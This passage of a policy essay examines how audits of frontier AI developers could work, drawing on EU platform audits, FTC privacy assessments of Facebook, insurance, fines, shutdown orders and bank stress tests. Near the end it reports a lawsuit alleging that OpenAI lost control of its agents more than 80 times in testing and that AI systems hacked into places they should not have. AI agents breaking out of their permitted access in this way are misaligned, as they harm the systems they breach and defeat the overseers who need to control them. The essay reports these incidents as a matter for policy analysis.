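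Snapchat and Stripchat are more worrying cases because they had the best results in 2025, with no negative conclusions on any duty. According to Sarah K (2026) in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, an article for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, the Commission later opened proceedings against Snapchat over the grooming of children and weak age checks. It also preliminarily found that Stripchat had assessed its risks badly and had let children in by relying on users to state their own age.

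Neither case has produced a final decision. The Commission also chooses its targets partly by policy priority, which in 2026 included child safety, so a platform it did not act against may be no better than one it did. But if audit results had been a good guide to compliance, the Commission would have been unlikely to take action against both of the top performers within months.

The Commission found breaches with methods that auditors could have used. In May 2026 it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for a poor risk assessment. An independent testing organization had bought products on the platform, and a very high percentage of the phone chargers chosen for testing failed basic safety standards (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine*). Temu called the fine disproportionate and said that the 2024 assessment did not reflect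 its current systems. Temu had published no audit by December 2025, so this is not a case of an auditor missing the problem. But EY, by its own description, tested Facebook's reporting tool by inspecting "a submission" and confirming that an automatic receipt followed. Submitting a few hundred test reports would have produced much better evidence.

In the X case, the Commission used the company's internal documents and evidence from civil-society groups. *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X* (Alaphilippe, 2026) also reports that the Commission rejected X's argument that platforms needed more guidelines before the law could apply to them. That weakens the auditors' best excuse for not interpreting the law, that nobody has told them what its broad terms require. But the Commission didn't publish its decision, and the public can read it only because a committee of the US House of Representatives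 released it in January 2026. Published decisions would give auditors more help in learning how the regulator interprets the law.

### PwC's assessments of Facebook

In 2011 Facebook agreed to settle US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges that it had deceived users about their privacy. The order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and to have an independent professional assess the programme every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

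Under the order, PwC had to describe Facebook's privacy controls, explain why they suited the company's size and business, and certify whether they worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. PwC based its conclusion on the programme as Facebook's managers had described it. The lawyer Megan Gray argued in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that people often mistook such assessments for audits, even though these could rest largely on the assertions of a company's managers.

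In 2014 a personality-quiz app collected data on as many as 87 million Facebook users, most of whom had never used the app but were friends of people who had. The data went to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that later worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Facebook learned of the transfer in December 2015 but didn't tell the affected users. PwC's next report, covering the two years to February 11, 2017, concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively throughout.

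When the scandal broke in March 2018, the public could read only a version of that report from which the FTC had redacted much of the detail about Facebook's controls and how PwC had tested them. Readers could see the favourable conclusion but had little means of judging it. They couldn't tell whether PwC had known about Cambridge Analytica and thought it unimportant, or had never heard of it.

The redactions in the public version of the assessment also hid a useful finding. In 2013 PwC examined Facebook's agreements to share data with makers of phones and other devices, and found only limited evidence that Facebook checked whether those companies followed its rules. The New York Times reported this in *Facebook Failed to Police How Its Partners Handled User Data* (2018), after Facebook disclosed it in a letter to Senator Ron Wyden. An outsider who had read the finding in 2013 would have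 had good reason to ask how Facebook supervised app developers too. PwC's tests therefore had some value, even though its published conclusions were badly misleading.

In 2019 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the earlier order, partly by failing to screen app developers before giving them access to users' data. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, without admitting or denying the allegations, and to accept a new order that changed the assessments in several ways:

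- The assessor must gather and test evidence itself, and may not rely primarily on what Facebook's managers say.
- It must identify gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme.
- The FTC can approve or remove the assessor.
- The assessor reports every quarter to an independent privacy committee of Facebook's board.
- Facebook may not mislead the assessor.

In May 2023 the FTC said that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme that posed substantial risks to the public. Meta, Facebook's parent company, dismissed the FTC's action as a political stunt. It isn't clear whether the change of assessor, the explicit instructions to look for weaknesses or the regulator's power to remove the assessor mattered most. But it is encouraging that the report was much more critical than earlier ones even though the company still paid the assessor.

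### What carries over to AI

European auditors mostly checked procedures when a duty required difficult judgments about risk, and AI auditors will be at least as tempted to do the same. A law could prevent this by requiring auditors to test at least some safeguards themselves and to say whether they think the developer's thresholds are reasonable.

AI laws should also state that an open investigation doesn't excuse an auditor from reaching a conclusion. Otherwise a developer under investigation after a serious incident could go for years without an outside opinion on the safeguards that failed.

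Auditors under the DSA give a separate conclusion on each duty, so a reader can at least see that one platform failed on child protection and another on advertising. This is better than the Illinois law's approach, which asks for a single finding of substantial compliance with a whole section. An AI auditor could follow the DSA and report separately on testing before release, the security of model weights and internal governance. Regulators should leave out the European rule that one failure makes the overall opinion negative.

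Auditors of AI developers may find some of the work easier. Much of the trouble in Europe comes from broad words in the law, such as "systemic" and "proportionate", that auditors didn't want to interpret. Auditors can mostly avoid that problem where an AI developer has made specific promises in its framework.

Mistakes by auditors of AI developers will be much harder to find. Anyone could see that X was selling checkmarks, researchers knew when X refused them data, and consumer groups could buy toys from Temu and test them. Outsiders have no comparable way to find out whether a developer skipped a biological-weapons test or left its model weights exposed. Back-checks like those in Gujarat are therefore even more important for AI than for platforms.

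## Who acts on a result

Finding a problem makes people safer only if someone acts on it, and an auditor usually can't force a developer to act. Auditors in Illinois will be able to recommend improvements but not require them. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, an IVO could also refer violations to the US attorney general, but it couldn't fine a developer or take a model off the market. Other people make those decisions, and they have different reasons for reading an audit.

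| Who reads the result | Decision it could change | What limits its effect |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Whether to fund the developer, and at what price | They can lose only what they invested |
| Insurers | Whether to cover the developer or its customers, and on what terms | They can lose only the amount of the policy |
| Business customers | Which model to buy, and what to let it do | Most victims of a catastrophe would be other people |
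| Government buyers | Which developers can win contracts | Officials may have other reasons to favour or exclude a company |
| Courts | Whether a developer was careless, and what it owes | They usually act after the harm |
| Regulators | Whether to fine a developer or restrict a model | Redacted reports, narrow powers and political pressure |

### Customers, governments and insurers

Large business customers may be able to see more of an audit than the public can. They already ask software suppliers for SOC 2 reports, in which an accounting firm describes and tests the supplier's security controls. Suppliers normally share these reports under a confidentiality agreement instead of publishing them. A bank could likewise insist on reading an AI developer's full audit report before signing a large contract.

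The bank would mainly want to know about risks to itself. One is losing access to the model, as Anthropic's customers did in June when the company disabled Claude Fable 5 to comply with the Commerce Department's order. A customer worried about another suspension has a commercial reason to look for serious findings. But it could protect itself by keeping a second supplier, which wouldn't make the first developer any safer.

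Governments can act on audit results through purchasing even where they can't agree on regulation. The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own audit duties on developers, but according to Lori Trahan's office it would preserve their rules on what they buy and use. A state could therefore refuse to buy models from any developer whose IVO had found its safeguards inadequate. It should announce this rule before the results come out, because officials can also use purchasing to settle other disputes. The Defense Department, for example, labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a disagreement over how the military could use its models.

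Some insurers may prefer not to judge AI risks at all. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. A convincing audit might persuade an insurer to offer cover again, or to charge a careful developer less. The insurer could also make a safeguard a condition of the policy, as it might require sprinklers in a warehouse.

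But an insurer has little reason to care how bad the worst outcome would be. Suppose it sells a developer $1 billion of cover, and an audit raises its estimate of the yearly chance of a full claim from 0.1% to 0.2%. It should charge about $1 million a year more, whether the accident is likely to cost society $1 billion or $1 trillion.

### Why a share price is a poor gauge of catastrophic risk

Shareholders also overlook harm that exceeds the company's value. Suppose an audit shows that a developer worth $100 billion is 0.1 percentage points more likely to cause $1 trillion in harm. Society's expected loss rises by $1 billion. Shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, so their expected loss rises by at most $100 million, or 0.1% of its value. If the harm were $10 trillion, society's expected loss would rise by $10 billion, but shareholders' would still rise by at most $100 million.

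Researchers would struggle to detect such a small fall in the share price. If the shares typically move by 2% a day for unrelated reasons, researchers would need more than 1,500 similar announcements to distinguish an average fall of 0.1% from chance.

Incidents can also drive away a developer's customers and prompt regulation, and incidents short of a catastrophe are much more likely than catastrophes. Suppose the same audit also raises the estimated chance of a serious but limited incident by 10 percentage points, and such an incident would cost the developer 15% of its value. The shares should then lose about 1.5% of their value, or $1.5 billion, which is more than society's expected loss from the catastrophe.

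Investors could respond strongly to an audit, which could discipline the developer. But the size of any fall in the share price would mostly reflect the risk of losing business. A finding that a chatbot leaks customers' files might hurt it more than a finding that the chatbot helps people make weapons. If a finding led to new regulation, the rules would also burden the developer's rivals, so its own shareholders would bear only part of the cost.

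### Fines for a bad result

In Illinois, a bad audit result won't be a violation in itself. Developers will be liable to fines for skipping the audit, failing to publish required documents, making misleading statements, failing to report a serious incident or breaking their own frameworks. If an auditor finds that a developer broke its framework, the state attorney general will have a good reason to sue but will still have to prove the violation in court. If the auditor finds only that the developer's internal controls are poor, the state may have no grounds to fine it.

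Only the attorney general can sue to collect these fines, and the office will normally start with a redacted report. The law leaves other legal duties in place, so someone injured in an accident could still sue the developer for negligence and use a critical audit as evidence.

The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives has much larger penalties. A developer that broke its framework could owe up to $1 million for each day of the violation, and the U.S. attorney general could ask a court to order it to comply. Anthropic's filters didn't run on contractors' chats for about 330 days (eleven months). If a similar gap broke a developer's framework, the maximum federal fine would be about $330 million, compared with $1 million in Illinois if the state treated it as a single first violation. In the earlier example, that potential fine would justify spending $100 million on safeguards if the auditor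 was strict, but not if it was lenient.

The bill is weak when an IVO finds that a developer's safeguards are inadequate. The developer must respond to the recommended corrections and faces a fine if it misrepresents its response to the government, but the bill doesn't list failing to make the corrections as a violation. The Under Secretary's regulations might fill this gap, because they must cover when corrective action is mandatory, though that clause may refer only to corrections by the IVO. Congress could add a deadline for serious corrections and a fine for missing it.

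### Emergency orders and shutdowns

The FRONTIER Act has a stronger remedy for the most urgent cases:

1. If an IVO determines that a model's inadequate safeguards pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.
2. The Secretary can issue a provisional order that suspends or restricts the model's development, release or internal use. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order expires after 45 days.
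3. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It expires after 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a fresh finding.
4. The developer can demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order, and can then go to federal court.

Breaking an order could cost a developer up to $10 million per violation per day, and a willful violation would be a crime.

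These orders would be a big improvement on the letter Anthropic received in June, which gave no details of the security concern. An emergency order would have to describe the danger and state what would end the restrictions. The bill would also make these orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still try to avoid the procedure by citing another reason, such as export control.

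The bill doesn't make clear how dangerous a model must be to pose an imminent catastrophic risk, which it defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so read literally, the definition could cover almost any released model with inadequate safeguards. A court might well require something closer to an emergency, in which case a model with a 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe might not qualify.

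An IVO might also hesitate to make the referral. The 72 hours begin only when the IVO reaches its own conclusion, so one afraid of losing its client could delay the referral by continuing to investigate. The Secretary doesn't have to wait for a referral, but might not know about the danger without one.

Proposals in the expert report that Newsom commissioned in California would let state officials order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous AI system, according to CalMatters. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they could shut down their models in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature to enact "real shutdown authority".

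An audit could help here even though the proposed trigger is a company's refusal to act. An auditor could run a shutdown drill and report how long it took and whether any copies of the model kept running. These results would be much easier to check than an estimate of catastrophic risk, and readers could compare them across developers.

Officials will probably be reluctant to shut down a model that many people depend on, so they also need milder powers. The FRONTIER Act allows partial orders, which could restrict one dangerous use or a particular group of users. Such an order would often be a more credible threat than a shutdown.

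### Legal protection and the choice of auditor

California's SB 813 gives audits a role in lawsuits. According to the law firm Pillsbury, an early version would have given a developer certified by a private body an "affirmative defense" against some claims, which can defeat a claim even if the person suing proves the rest of the case. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is much weaker. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

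Strong legal protection would encourage developers to look for lenient auditors. Suppose a developer expects to lose $100 million in lawsuits. If a pass is a complete defence, it saves the developer the whole amount. If a court weighs the pass as evidence, suppose that a pass from the strict auditor reduces the expected loss by 50%, while one from the lenient auditor reduces it by only 5%, because opposing lawyers can show that it passes almost everyone. Suppose also that failing either audit adds 20% to the loss. With the pass rates from the earlier example, the average savings are:

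| Developer and legal rule | Lenient auditor | Strict auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate, pass is a complete defence | $88 million | $16 million |
| Adequate, pass is a complete defence | $99 million | $94 million |
| Inadequate, court weighs the pass | $2.5 million | $1 million |
| Adequate, court weighs the pass | $4.8 million | $46.5 million |

If passing an audit is a complete defence in court, developers prefer the lenient auditor whether or not their safeguards are adequate. If courts instead weigh a pass as evidence, developers with adequate safeguards have a strong reason to choose the strict auditor, while those with inadequate safeguards still slightly prefer the lenient one. The choice of auditor would then help outsiders tell which developers have adequate safeguards.

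The enacted wording is therefore better than the early version, but it works this way only if courts can find out how strict an auditor is. Courts should also consider what the audit found, because SB 813 makes the fact of an audit relevant without mentioning its result. A developer could argue that hiring an auditor proves it was careful, even if it ignored the findings.

Because SB 813 doesn't require an audit, developers might also skip one for fear that a bad report would help the other side. If audits were mandatory, developers couldn't skip them but might still be tempted to hire a lenient auditor.

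The FRONTIER Act would protect the auditors instead. Nobody could sue a licensed IVO over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, except for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's willful misconduct. The person suing would need clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had met its legal duties and followed the government's rules could not be guilty of such misconduct.

There is a good argument for some immunity, because no small nonprofit could pay for a $1 trillion accident and few would take the work if they might have to. But the immunity also covers carelessness, so an IVO's main financial reason to be careful would be to keep its license. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license if models the IVO had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to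 make.

That exception rewards honest criticism, but it could also lead an IVO to recommend 200 corrections so that it can blame the developer for whatever goes wrong. Regulators could discourage this by requiring IVOs to rank their recommendations by severity.

### A lawsuit that did not wait for an audit

On November 16, 2026, before any of the new audit duties had taken effect, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and competed unfairly by building dangerous models without necessary safeguards and misleading the public about their safety. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

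California says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had discovered. If the figure is right, a state investigation that began in September found within weeks what published reports had not. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. No court has yet tested the allegations, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

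OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. It has a point about comparisons, because Anthropic and Meta have also said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. The figure of 80 doesn't show that OpenAI is less safe than its rivals unless they publish counts made in the same way. But the reply does little to answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

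Bonta's complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, so other developers may conclude it's safer to disclose less. Compulsory audits could reduce this problem, because a developer couldn't avoid scrutiny by keeping quiet.

Other states have also sued without waiting for an audit. The Florida Attorney General's Office brought what it calls the first state-led lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, alleging that they ignored safety warnings and concealed serious risks. At least eight states have sued over ChatGPT's effects on children and other users. A catastrophic-risk audit wouldn't cover most of those effects.

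### Public promises and the tools to enforce them

The Cato Institute thinks that voluntary promises could provide much of the discipline that supporters expect from new audit laws. Under the White House accord, developers publicly promised internal controls and outside audits. If one broke its promise, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could punish it. Developers could choose auditors who have no government license and change their methods as the technology changed. After an accident, the audits could help a court distinguish recklessness from an honest mistake.

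The FTC can punish deception, but this can take years. Its 2011 settlement with Facebook included no fine, and the $5 billion penalty came eight years later. The FTC also has to find out that a company has broken its promise, which is difficult because the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the audits.

Vague promises are also hard to enforce. Cato itself asks who would decide whether a developer's controls are "robust", and whether a good audit would protect the developer from legal action. It also worries that new developers may never sign, and that the government could impose sanctions with little justification because the accord sets no limits on them. These are serious objections to relying on the accord alone. Specific commitments, such as finishing a biological-weapons test before release, would be much easier to enforce.

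Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, used to lead Meta's strategy for responsible AI. She argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and cites the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). In a paper she co-wrote in September, she also warns that companies could capture the system of outside testing, or use it as a "regulatory moat" that keeps out smaller rivals.

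The FRONTIER Act illustrates her concern because it has no penalty for ignoring an IVO's corrections. OpenAI supports the bill's independent audits but hasn't endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. Developers would show more commitment by accepting mandatory corrections than by welcoming testing.

### Whether scrutiny alone changes conduct

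Banking offers some evidence that close questioning can reduce risk even when no one passes or fails. The European Banking Authority's 2016 stress test covered 51 large banks and had no pass mark. Supervisors challenged the banks' own projections, as they had in the American test of 2009. In *The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny in the EU-wide stress test*, Kok, Müller and colleagues (2023) found that the tested banks later reduced their credit risk, the risk that borrowers won't repay, compared with banks outside the test.

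Kok and colleagues used confidential supervisory data and a method called difference-in-differences:

effect of the test = change in risk at tested banks − change in risk at untested banks

For example, if a measure of credit risk fell from 10% to 8% at tested banks and from 10% to 9% at untested ones, the estimated effect would be a fall of one percentage point. Subtracting the change at untested banks removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a growing economy.

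They also measured how many interactions each bank had with supervisors during the test, how long these lasted and how much they could affect the bank's results. Risk fell more at banks that had faced more intrusive scrutiny. Higher capital charges and greater transparency had no similar effect. This casts doubt on the expectation that published audit results will discipline AI developers through the market.

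The study is good evidence but weaker than the Gujarat experiment, because nobody chose the tested banks at random. Large banks might have reduced their risk anyway, for reasons that didn't apply to smaller ones. Supervisors may also have asked the most questions of banks with the most room to improve.

AI auditors could copy the questioning by challenging a developer's risk estimates several times before writing their report. But Kok and colleagues found that scrutiny worked only where a bank already had a strong risk-management culture. If the same is true of AI, audits will do the least to improve developers with weak risk-management cultures, which need it most. The bank supervisors also had powers that most AI auditors lack. They could raise a bank's capital requirement or restrict its dividends, so a bank had good reason to take their questions seriously even in a test it couldn't fail.
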